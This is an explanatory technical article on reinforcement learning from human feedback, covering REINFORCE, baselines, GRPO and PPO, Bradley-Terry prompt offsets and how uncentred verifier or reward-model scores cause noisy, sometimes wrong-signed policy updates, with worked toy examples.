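# Why raw verifier marks and Bradley-Terry scores give noisy policy-gradient updates in RLHF

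## Policy gradients, verifiers and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on grades for its own responses to prompts. A grader gives each response a single number, and an optimiser uses that number to make the response more or less likely in future. In RLHF the grader is a reward model, a second neural network that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of responses. Where a program can check the answer, as it can for much of mathematics and coding, it replaces the reward model, and the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Both methods use the number in the same kind of update rule, a policy gradient. In both, the grader's design sets the number's zero point regardless of how well the model usually does on that prompt, and this mismatch causes part of the noise in training.

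### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because for each prompt $x$ it defines a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for every possible response $y$. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

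A training step starts with a prompt. The policy samples a response, and the grader gives it a raw score $R(x,y)$. The training program then computes the log-probability gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the direction in parameter space that makes this particular response more likely. Finally it moves the parameters along that direction, by a distance proportional to the score:

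$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small positive number. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Its justification is a formula that Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give in the notation of language models:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

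$J(\theta)$ is the average score that the policy earns, $\nabla J(\theta)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the training prompts $x$ and the responses $y$ that the policy writes to them. For one prompt, the average score is the sum over all responses of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) R(x,y)$, and only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. Differentiating gives a sum of terms $R(x,y) \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and the factor $\pi_\theta$ turns the sum back into an average over the policy's own responses. There are too many possible responses to list, so we estimate this average from a sample. The estimate doesn't require differentiating the score, so any function can serve as the grader, as Xiao and Zhu (2026) point out in *Foundations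 of Large Language Models*.

A policy-gradient step makes a sampled response more likely if its multiplier $R(x,y)$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, which is how Lambert introduces the rule in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This follows because, to a first approximation, the step changes $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ by $\alpha R(x,y)$ times the squared length of its gradient, which is never negative. A response with a multiplier of zero contributes nothing to the update, but its probability may still change because the other responses in the batch change the same parameters.

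Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of one response lowers the total probability of the others. Suppose a toy policy has three possible responses to a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It has one parameter per response (a logit, which the softmax function turns into a probability) and a learning rate of 1, far larger than anyone would use on a real model. The policy samples C, and the grader gives it a score of 0.8. One REINFORCE step, which multiplies the gradient of C's log-probability by this score, raises C from 0.20 to 0.40 and lowers A to 0.35 and B to 0.25. With a multiplier of −0.8, C would instead fall to 0.09, and A and B would rise to 0.61 and 0.31. In a real language model, all responses share the same parameters, so changing the probability of one response can move the probabilities of similar responses in the same direction.

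### Two kinds of grader

A verifier is a program or rule that marks a response 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. It might compare the final line of a calculation with a known answer, or check that the response is within a word limit. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function of this kind, which gives a fixed reward for a verified answer and 0 for anything else.

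*ReSyn* (2026), a later paper on RLVR, describes the general aim of the update as making solutions with a positive reward more likely and incorrect ones less likely. With raw marks, the REINFORCE formula directly does only the first. A failed response scores 0, so its term in the update is zero, and it loses probability only when raising the probability of a passing response lowers its own.

Tact and clarity have no checking program. For qualities like these, developers show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and fit a reward model to the choices. The standard statistical link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score that the reward model gives to a response,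 turns this into

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance for the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. Training then minimises the loss

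$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the recorded pairs, where $y_c$ is the response that the person chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. A gap of 1 in the right direction costs 0.31 and the same gap in the wrong direction costs 1.31, so the fit pulls the chosen response above the rejected one. Only the difference enters. Adding the same constant to every score for one prompt leaves the predicted preferences as they were, a well-known gap in what preference data can settle, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note.

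The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into one number. It can therefore score a response without comparing it to another. Xiao and Zhu point out that developers train the reward model to rank pairs of responses, then use it during RLHF to score each response independently. Ranking requires only the difference between two scores, but REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by the score itself.

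RLHF runs commonly subtract one more term from the score, a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model. Many RLVR runs leave it out, according to Lambert.

### A score with no reference point

In the toy example, C scored 0.8 and the update doubled its probability. Suppose the same reward model would have given A 0.95 and B 0.90. The policy's average score on this prompt is then 0.905. C is the policy's worst response, yet one update has made it the most likely. We need the scores of A and B, as well as C's 0.8, to recognize this problem.

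The rule is still right on average. The policy produces A half the time and B three times in ten, and each of those draws lowers C's logit. C's logit falls by an average of 0.021 per step. But a single draw of C raises it by 0.64, about thirty times as much, so it takes many samples to distinguish the small, correct decrease from the noise.

The original REINFORCE algorithm already included a remedy. Lambert recounts that Williams scaled the update by $r - b$ rather than by $r$ alone, which is the "offset reinforcement" in the algorithm's acronym. Here $r$ is the raw score and $b$ is a baseline, a number that does not depend on the response being scored. A response's advantage is its score minus the policy's average score for the same prompt. In practice, trainers use an estimate of the advantage. With the true average of 0.905 as the baseline, C has an advantage of −0.105, and the same draw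 that doubled its probability now lowers it from 0.20 to 0.18.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that subtracting a baseline changes the measure from how good the outcome was to how much better or worse it was than one should have expected. Han and Hu show that this leaves the average update over many samples unchanged, so any benefit from a baseline must come from reducing the noise.

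Two families of algorithm are commonly used for language models, and the relevant difference between them is how they compute the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains another network, the value model, to predict the policy's expected score, and compares each result with that prediction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt in one training step and subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score.

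GRPO is appealing partly because it avoids a separate value model, which can be expensive to maintain for a large language model (Pan, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026, *ABC*). GRPO and PPO both clip the update to keep one batch from moving the policy too far. *OR Else* (2026) replaces the clipping but keeps GRPO's group-relative advantages, treating the two as separate design choices. Clipping limits how much a response's probability changes, while the sign of the advantage determines whether it rises or falls. In GRPO, the advantage is positive for a response that scores above the group mean and negative for one that scores below it.

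PPO and GRPO reduce this noise by subtracting an estimate of the policy's average reward from each raw score, such as 0, 1 or 0.8, before using it to weight the gradient. Some noise remains because PPO's value model can predict badly and GRPO's estimate is the mean of only a handful of responses.

### Meanings of "calibrated"

Calling raw scores "uncalibrated" could mean several things. The word often refers to a model's stated confidence, as in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). In this sense, a calibrated model is correct on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Rewarding calibration can conflict with rewarding good answers. For example, the calibration reward in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) is high for a correct response that agrees with many others in its group, and for an incorrect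 response that agrees with few. If only one response in a group is correct and no two responses agree, the correct one gets the lowest reward, and the update lowers its probability. The paper's method avoids this by adding an ordinary reward for correctness.

*WildReward* (2026) calls a reward model well calibrated if it is more likely to have picked the better of two responses when the margin between their scores is wider.

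*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses "calibrated" in a sense closer to what a trainer needs. The reward must be a trustworthy probability that the answer is correct, and must remain so as the policy changes. On 25,600 samples from the policy during training, the reward's calibration error was half that of probabilities read in the usual way from the same 27-billion-parameter model's softmax output. But even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't show how a response compares with the policy's average on that problem. A response with a 0.8 chance of being correct is below average on a problem the policy solves 95% of the time, but well above average on one it solves 10% of the time.

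Comparing a response with a policy's own output fills this gap, and earlier work calls the result calibrated. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines the calibrated reward of a response as its expected win rate against responses that a stated policy writes to the same prompt, with a tie counting as half a win. Measured against the toy policy, A has a calibrated reward of 0.75, B of 0.35 and C of 0.10. Under this definition, the policy's own average is one half on every prompt, no matter how high the reward model's scores are. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the term in a related way. For each prompt, its procedure stores the rewards of a fixed set of responses from the starting model and adjusts new rewards by reference to them.

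From here on, a score is calibrated if its zero point and scale mean the same thing for every prompt, relative to what a stated policy produces. A win rate minus one half is calibrated. An exact advantage has a consistent zero point, the policy's average on each prompt, but its scale is not consistent, since an advantage of 0.1 may be a large margin on one prompt and a trivial one on another.

Anyone training on raw scores faces several problems, in roughly this order. They first have to work out what a 0, a 1 or a 0.8 from their grader means, and how often a single update will push a response's probability in the wrong direction. Then they choose a baseline, and after that the size of the update. Groups in which every response gets the same score need separate treatment, because subtracting the mean leaves nothing to learn from. Some trainers instead score new responses against stored ones,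 or use a grader that compares responses directly. Errors in the scores themselves still remain, because no baseline can fix a grader that scores the wrong response higher.

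## What a raw 0, 1 or 0.8 says about a response

Suppose a Bradley-Terry reward model gives 0.8 to a response on prompt A and to a response on prompt B. The policy's responses average 1.5 on prompt A and 0.1 on prompt B, so the response to A is poor, 0.7 below the policy's average, and the response to B is good, 0.7 above it. A REINFORCE step on raw scores multiplies the log-probability gradient of each response by 0.8, which makes both more likely.

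Preference data cannot show that two responses with equal scores are equally good in an absolute sense.

### Prompt offsets

A constant added to every score for one prompt cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss, and the constant can differ between prompts. For any reward model $r$ and any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone, called the prompt offset, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$ has the same loss as $r$ on every recorded pair. If the chosen response on prompt A scores 2.2 and the rejected one 0.8, the loss is 0.22. Subtracting 10 from both scores gives −7.8 and −9.2, and the loss is still 0.22.

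In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent functions get identical losses under both Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings of several responses. A suitable choice of $c$ can therefore reverse the order of two scores from different prompts without making the fit any worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that scores from different prompts should not be compared directly, and they also show that PPO is sensitive to these offsets.

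*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) also gives this result. Adding an offset $c(x)$ to the reward doesn't change the likelihood of the preference data, but it shifts a policy's average score by the average of $c(x)$ over prompts. This is a problem for a method that steers the reward model towards, or away from, reward functions under which a policy can achieve a high average score. The method therefore has to subtract the average score of a stated "calibration policy" on the same prompts, which cancels $c(x)$.

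The loss doesn't determine the offsets, but in practice a trained network's offsets are fairly regular. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) had five Llama and Gemma models each write 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, then scored the responses with three Bradley-Terry reward models. They then predicted each language model's average score on a prompt from the prompt alone, using a linear model on an off-the-shelf text embedding. For one of the reward models, the predictions explained between 46% and 59% of the variance on held-out prompts, depending on which language model had written the responses.

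Hasanaliyev and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, since the averages could be arbitrary in theory. They speculate that a network trained on many prompts with few responses each may settle on a single scale because that helps it generalise. Refusals, which may score low whatever the prompt, could also contribute. Either way, a prompt's average score combines the offset with how well the model really does on that prompt, and no one can separate the two from the scores alone.

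### The sigmoid of a single score

Putting a single score through the logistic function does not give a probability, though the result is often read as one. The function turns 0.8 into 0.69, but this does not mean the response is 69% likely to be good, or to win.

The field's vocabulary encourages people to read a single score as log odds. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF paper on summaries of Reddit posts, describes a reward model that predicts the log odds that a summary is the better one, and uses its output as the reward for PPO. In the Bradley-Terry formula, however, the log odds are the difference between two scores. A score of 0.8 gives a 69% chance of winning only against an opponent that scores exactly zero. Against an opponent with the policy's average score, the same 0.8 has a 33% chance of winning on prompt A and a 67% chance on prompt B. *A Unified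 Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on win probabilities, so its formula for an ordinary reward model also needs the score of a ground-truth answer to the same prompt.

A score of 0 has no special meaning on a Bradley-Terry model's scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) ran their best Bradley-Terry model on the responses in RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers. Scores ranged from −33.50 to 2.654. A response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be chosen or rejected, whereas the logistic function would put its probability of being chosen at about three in ten million. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that anyone who needs a real probability from such a score, for example to decide whether an answer is safe to release, has to fit a separate calibration step.

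### A verifier's 0 and 1

Unlike with Bradley-Terry scores, adding a constant to the verifier marks for one prompt would change their meaning, because a 1 means a pass whatever the prompt. But how much a trainer learns about a response from a pass depends on the success rate $p$, the probability that the current policy passes on that prompt.

When the policy's pass rate on a prompt is $p = 0.95$, another pass is 0.05 above its average and carries 0.07 bits of information ($-\log_2 p$). At $p = 0.05$, a pass is 0.95 above average, nineteen times as much, and carries 4.3 bits. REINFORCE multiplies both gradients by 1 because the raw mark is 1 in both cases. A failure, marked 0, is 0.95 below average at $p = 0.95$, where failures are rare, but only 0.05 below at $p = 0.05$, where the policy nearly always fails.

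A pass often gives little information about a response, because the other responses to the same prompt pass too. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies how to select responses across prompts. It used two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, to generate six responses to each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. All six responses passed the strict check on 218 prompts, and all six failed on 54.

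A pass can never be below the policy's average, because 1 is the highest mark. With a Bradley-Terry score no number guarantees that.

### One shift for the whole reward model

The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so OpenAI set it by hand in its early RLHF projects. After training a reward model on summaries, the team subtracted a constant from all its scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. For InstructGPT (2022), the RLHF model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI did the same with demonstrations written by labellers. Wu and colleagues also mention a zero-average constraint as an optional part of fitting a reward model.

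Subtracting one global constant from every score fixes the most basic problem. If a reward model gives typical responses about −15, raw REINFORCE makes nearly every sampled response less likely, whether good or bad, and the shift brings typical scores back to around zero. But the shift is the same for every prompt. Suppose the reference answers to prompts A and B score 1.5 and 0.1, which are also the policy's average scores on those prompts. Their mean is 0.8, so the shift subtracts 0.8 from every score. Both of the responses from the start of this section then score exactly 0 and contribute nothing to the update, though the response to A is clearly worse than the policy's usual response and the response to B is clearly better.

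In many uses of the Bradley-Terry model, fixing a single constant is enough to determine all the scores. According to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), one linear constraint, such as making the scores sum to zero, does this if the comparisons connect all the items. Chatbot leaderboards easily meet that condition. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, where a chain of matches links any model to any other.

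Reward-model data look quite different. Sun and colleagues describe the typical case as $N$ responses with only $N/2$ comparisons, so each response is compared once. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. With 10,000 prompts there are 10,000 such constants, and fixing a global shift removes only one. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, makes the same point about whole domains. If annotators never compare responses across domains, the data provide no basis for comparing scores between them.

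Scores for different prompts are not fully independent, because one network produces them all and treats similar prompts similarly. That is probably part of why Hasanaliyev and colleagues could predict the averages. But this link comes from the network's generalisation, and no annotator has checked it. Sun and colleagues argue for changing the data instead. They find no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt. If annotators also compared responses to different prompts, their judgements would link those prompts' scores.

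### Reward models trained on ratings

Some reward models have an absolute scale because developers train them on ratings instead of choices between responses. In the HelpSteer2 data that Wang and colleagues used, annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. The reward model learns to predict this rating by minimizing the squared error.

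Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show exactly where the scale comes from. For $n$ responses to one prompt with scores $r_j$, ratings $h_j$ and errors $e_j = r_j - h_j$, the average squared error splits into two terms:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2$$

Bars denote averages over the $n$ responses. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the term in $e_j - \bar e$ unchanged. The term $(\bar r - \bar h)^2$ penalises any gap between the average score and the average rating, and the Bradley-Terry loss has no such term. If the ratings are 2 and 3 and the model predicts 3 and 4, the Bradley-Terry loss is the same as for perfect predictions, while the squared error is 1 instead of 0.

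They also tested the extra term by training small reward models with the correct prompt averages, with averages shuffled between prompts, or without the term. They then used each model to pick the best 30% of 4,492 responses to 1,123 new prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the responses picked using the model with correct averages had a mean rating of 3.35, compared with 3.23 without the term. The model without the term was slightly better at ordering two responses to the same prompt, with 76.1% correct compared with 75.3%. So the absolute scale helped when choosing among responses to different prompts, but had no visible benefit when comparing responses to the same prompt.

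Wang and colleagues reach a compatible view. On RewardBench, which only compares responses to the same prompt, their best rating-trained model scored 93.0 and their best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7, practically a tie. They recommend rating-trained models for filtering data by an absolute threshold, and favour Bradley-Terry models for RLHF.

For policy gradients, an absolute rating has roughly the same limitation as a verifier's mark, because neither measures how a response compares with the policy's average on that prompt. A predicted rating of 3 always means "mostly helpful", but it is a poor result on a prompt where the policy averages 3.6.

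### Splitting the variance of the scores

How much any of this matters for a given reward model and policy is something a trainer can measure before training starts. The procedure is to take a few hundred prompts from the training set, sample $k$ responses to each from the policy, and score them all. Each prompt then has a mean score and a variance around that mean, computed with $k - 1$ in the denominator. The within-prompt variance $V_w$ is the average of the prompts' variances. The between-prompt variance $V_b$ comes from the spread of the prompt means, with one correction. A mean of $k$ noisy scores is itself noisy, which inflates the spread by $V_w / k$, so

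$$V_b = \operatorname{Var}(\text{prompt means}) - \frac{V_w}{k}, \qquad \text{between-prompt share} = \frac{V_b}{V_b + V_w}$$

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski make the same correction when estimating how much prompt means vary. The table extends the example to four prompts with $k = 4$, far too few for practical use.

| Prompt | Scores of the four responses | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 1.3, 1.7, 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.353 |
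| B | −0.5, −0.1, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.267 |
| D | 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.247 |

The average of the last column gives $V_w = 0.292$. The four means have a variance of 0.353, and subtracting 0.292/4 = 0.073 leaves $V_b = 0.280$. The share is 0.280/0.572, or 49%, so about half of the variation in raw scores reflects which prompt the policy was answering. Subtracting the overall mean of 0.8 from every score leaves the share at 49%. Subtracting 2 from prompt B's scores alone raises the share to 88% without changing how well the reward model fits its preference data.

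Real reward models have between-prompt shares similar to the toy example's. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to score the HelpSteer2 validation set, which has 519 prompts with two responses each. The between-prompt shares ranged from 34% to 64%. The estimate for human ratings of the same responses was −1%, effectively zero (the correction for noise can push a small estimate below zero). The offsets that Bradley-Terry training leaves free cannot fully explain the models' shares, because the three models trained on ratings had shares of 34%, 51% and 57%, not much lower than the 45% to 64% of the three trained on pairs.

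A large between-prompt share is not always an error. In the older HelpSteer data, people's ratings had a between-prompt share of 26%. When the average score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt was subtracted from each response's score, the top 30% of responses had lower helpfulness ratings than the top 30% by raw score, by 0.07 to 0.33 points across all six models. The prompt averages evidently carried some information about which prompts had good responses. That information is useful for picking data from a large pool, but it doesn't help a trainer decide which of several responses to one prompt to reinforce, because the prompt's average is the same for all of them.

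The variance of verifier marks can be split the same way. These marks have no offset, so the between-prompt part reflects difficulty. On a prompt with success rate $p$, the within-prompt variance is $p(1-p)$. If half the prompts have $p = 0.95$ and half have $p = 0.05$, the within-prompt variance is 0.0475 and the between-prompt variance is 0.2025, which is 81% of the total. With many prompts, a few responses per prompt are enough to estimate that share, but they give a poor estimate of any single prompt's $p$. At $p = 0.05$, four responses all fail 81% of the time, and 32 responses all fail 19% of the time.

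## How a score without a reference pushes responses up or down at random

A prompt offset is the same for every response to a prompt, so it carries no information about which response is better. REINFORCE still multiplies each response's log-probability gradient by the full score, including the offset. The offset's contributions cancel exactly in expectation, but over the few responses in one training step they leave a remainder that depends on which responses the policy happened to sample.

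### Why a constant cancels on average

Suppose a trainer adds a constant $c$ to every score for one prompt. The expected update changes by $c$ times the average log-probability gradient, and that average is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first equality uses the chain rule, as in the derivation of REINFORCE. The third holds because the probabilities sum to one for any parameters. The constant can differ between prompts, since the sum covers the responses to a single prompt, but it must not depend on which response the policy sampled. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the same proof one token at a time, so the constant can also depend on the tokens written so far.

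A training step replaces the expectation with an average over $N$ sampled responses. Writing $g_i$ for the log-probability gradient of the $i$-th response and $\bar g$ for the average of these gradients over the sample, the update becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (R_i + c)\, g_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\, g_i + c\,\bar g$$

The extra term $c\,\bar g$ is zero on average but almost never zero in a particular sample. In the toy policy from earlier, where responses A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each entry of $\bar g$ is a response's share of the sample minus its probability. If four draws give A three times and C once, the shares are 0.75, 0 and 0.25, so $\bar g$ is (0.25, −0.30, 0.05).

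An offset of 2 then adds 0.5 to A's logit and 0.1 to C's, and subtracts 0.6 from B's. B falls only because it did not come up in those four draws, and a different sample would have given a different push. The expected update, which reflects the actual differences in score, is +0.0225 for A, −0.0015 for B and −0.021 for C. The offset's contribution to this sample is more than twenty times as large as the expected update for A, and about five times as large for C, where it is also in the wrong direction.

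So a positive offset favours the responses that the policy happened to oversample, and a negative offset penalises them. The noise has a standard deviation proportional to $|c|/\sqrt{N}$, so doubling the offset doubles the noise, and returning it to its earlier level takes four times as many responses.

### A policy with two responses

Pan and colleagues work through the smallest possible case in an appendix. The policy has one parameter $\theta$ and two responses, one that passes and scores 1 and one that fails and scores 0. The policy produces the passing response with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$. The log-probability gradient is $1-p$ for the passing response and $-p$ for the failing one, so increasing $\theta$ makes the passing response more likely.

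With raw marks, a pass changes $\theta$ by $1-p$ (omitting the learning rate) and a failure leaves it unchanged. The average update is $p(1-p)$ and its variance is $p(1-p)^3$. If we subtract the policy's average score, $p$, a pass changes $\theta$ by $(1-p)^2$ and a failure changes it by $(-p)(-p) = p^2$. The average update is still $p(1-p)$, but the variance is now $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$.

| Success rate $p$ | Average update | Variance, raw marks | Variance, mean subtracted | Best baseline |
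|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0729 | 0.0576 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.0576 | 0.1 |

Subtracting the mean mark removes about a fifth of the variance at $p = 0.1$ and all of it at $p = 0.5$, but multiplies the variance by 64 at $p = 0.9$. With raw marks at $p = 0.9$, the 90% of draws that pass each give an update of 0.1 and the failures give 0, both close to the average of 0.09. With the mean subtracted, a pass gives 0.01 and a failure gives 0.81. The average is the same, but 90% of it now comes from the rare failures.

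The last column comes from repeating the calculation with an arbitrary baseline $b$. A pass then gives $(1-p)(1-b)$ and a failure gives $pb$, and these differ by $1-p-b$. The variance of a quantity with two possible values is $p(1-p)$ times the square of their difference, so

$$\operatorname{Var} = p(1-p)(1-p-b)^2$$

The variance is zero at $b = 1-p$, where every draw gives the true gradient. Raw marks use $b = 0$, which is $1-p$ away from this best baseline. The policy's average mark, $b = p$, is $|1-2p|$ away. When $p > 2/3$, $b = 0$ is closer to the best baseline than the average is.

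The failure rate is the best baseline because rare responses have long gradients. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule that the minimum-variance baseline is an average score, with each response weighted by the squared length of its log-probability gradient. At $p = 0.9$, the failing response's gradient is nine times as long as the passing one's, so each failure counts 81 times as much as a pass, which pulls the weighted average down to 0.1.

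Raw marks give low variance on easy prompts because a failure scores exactly 0. Adding an offset of 2 to every score makes a failure score 2 and a pass 3. At $p = 0.5$, a pass then changes $\theta$ by +1.5 and a failure by −1. The average is still 0.25, but the variance rises 25-fold, from 0.0625 to 1.5625. At $p = 0.9$ it rises from 0.0009 to 0.397, well above the 0.0576 that mean subtraction gives. Subtracting the mean of the shifted scores, $2 + p$, removes the offset and restores the variances in the fourth column.

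With the offset in place and $p = 0.5$, a step that uses one response favours the failing response half the time. Averaging over eight responses reduces this to 36%, and over 100 to about 2%.

Language models can give far more than two responses, so whether subtracting the average helps them has to be tested. Pan and colleagues measured the variance of the first policy-gradient step on mathematics problems for Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using 4,096 responses. Subtracting a learned estimate of the average score cut the variance by about 30%. The verifier's marks had no offset, so the reduction should be larger for a Bradley-Terry model with sizeable offsets.

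In Pan and colleagues' training runs, the smallest model averaged 29.5% on the MATH500 benchmark with plain REINFORCE and 47.4% with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean as a baseline. The largest model scored 75.5% and 80.3%, respectively. Pan and colleagues attributed REINFORCE's lower scores to its variance, although the two algorithms differ in more than the baseline.

*Zero Collapse* (2026), a study of policy gradients where the reward drops suddenly to zero beyond a threshold, suggests that the benefit of a baseline also depends on the optimiser. Without a baseline, plain gradient steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ repeatedly moved the policy out of the high-reward region. A baseline made this much rarer, partly because updates then made samples with zero reward less likely. At ten times that learning rate, runs failed even with a baseline. With adaptive step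 sizes, which most language-model training uses, a baseline made much less difference.

### How often a response moves the wrong way

The wrong-sign rate is a more direct measure than variance and easier to picture. It is the share of responses that score below the policy's average for the prompt but get a positive multiplier, or score above it but get a negative one.

A simple model can be used to estimate how often a response is pushed the wrong way. In this model, each score is the global mean plus $c + q$, where $c$ is the gap between the prompt's average and the global mean, and $q$ is the response's true advantage. Both are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_q$. Sun and colleagues also assume normal scores with a separate mean for each prompt when they analyse comparisons across prompts. The trainer subtracts only the global mean, as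 OpenAI did in its early projects, so the multiplier is $c + q$. It has the wrong sign when $c$ and $q$ have opposite signs and $|c| > |q|$.

Dividing $q$ and $c$ by their standard deviations and plotting them as the two coordinates of a point makes every direction from the origin equally likely. The wrong-sign cases fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arctan(\sigma_c/\sigma_q)$. If $\sigma_c = 2$ and $\sigma_q = 1$, each wedge is 63.4 degrees wide, and together they cover 35% of the circle. The probability of the right sign is therefore

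$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_c^2}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt 5} \approx 65\%$$

A coin toss would get 50%.

A ratio of 2 to 1 corresponds to a between-prompt share of 80%. The six reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested had lower shares, from 34% to 64%. The wrong-sign rate for a between-prompt share $B$ is $\arcsin(\sqrt{B})/\pi$, so these models would have wrong-sign rates of 20% to 30%. A particular policy's rate could be higher or lower, depending on how much its responses vary.

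The 16 scores in the earlier example with four prompts have a share of 49%, for which the formula predicts that 25% of scores get the wrong sign. Subtracting their overall mean of 0.8 gives three of them (19%) the wrong sign and leaves another three at zero.

Responses close to the policy's average for their prompt are the most likely to get a multiplier with the wrong sign. With $\sigma_c = 2$ and $\sigma_q = 1$, a response 0.2 above its prompt's average has a 46% chance of a negative multiplier. The chance is 31% at 1 above average and 16% at 2 above. Subtracting a baseline cannot remove random error in the grades, and *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that this error also does the most damage near the average.

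Unlike Bradley-Terry scores and other graded rewards, raw verifier marks never push a response in the wrong direction, because a pass can't be below the policy's average and a failure can't be above it. The same is true if the trainer subtracts any constant between 0 and 1 from the marks.

Training as a whole can still go in the right direction when one response gets the wrong sign. On a prompt with an offset of +2, nearly every sampled response gets a positive multiplier, but the better ones get a larger multiplier, and by the zero-mean identity the expected update is the same as it would be without the offset. However, the policy needs more samples before the true differences between responses outweigh the randomness of sampling.

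The noise from an offset shared by all responses to a prompt disappears if the trainer subtracts their average score. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows this for one such advantage, the response's score minus the mean score of the others in its group. The paper rewrites this advantage as an average of score differences, and the offset cancels in each difference.

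A small group still gives a noisy average. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that when the group mean falls below the policy's true average, a response with a score between the two gets a positive advantage when it should get a negative one. This mainly affects graded rewards. With marks of 0 and 1, the group mean always lies between them, so a noisy mean can reduce an advantage to zero but can't change its sign.

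In *MC-GRPO*, Kim (2026) measured how often this happens. Kim sampled 128 responses per prompt for 250 prompts in each of three settings, and treated the sign of each response's advantage against the mean of all 128 as correct. Kim then recomputed the signs using random subsets of the responses. Sign errors were most common with subsets of two or four.

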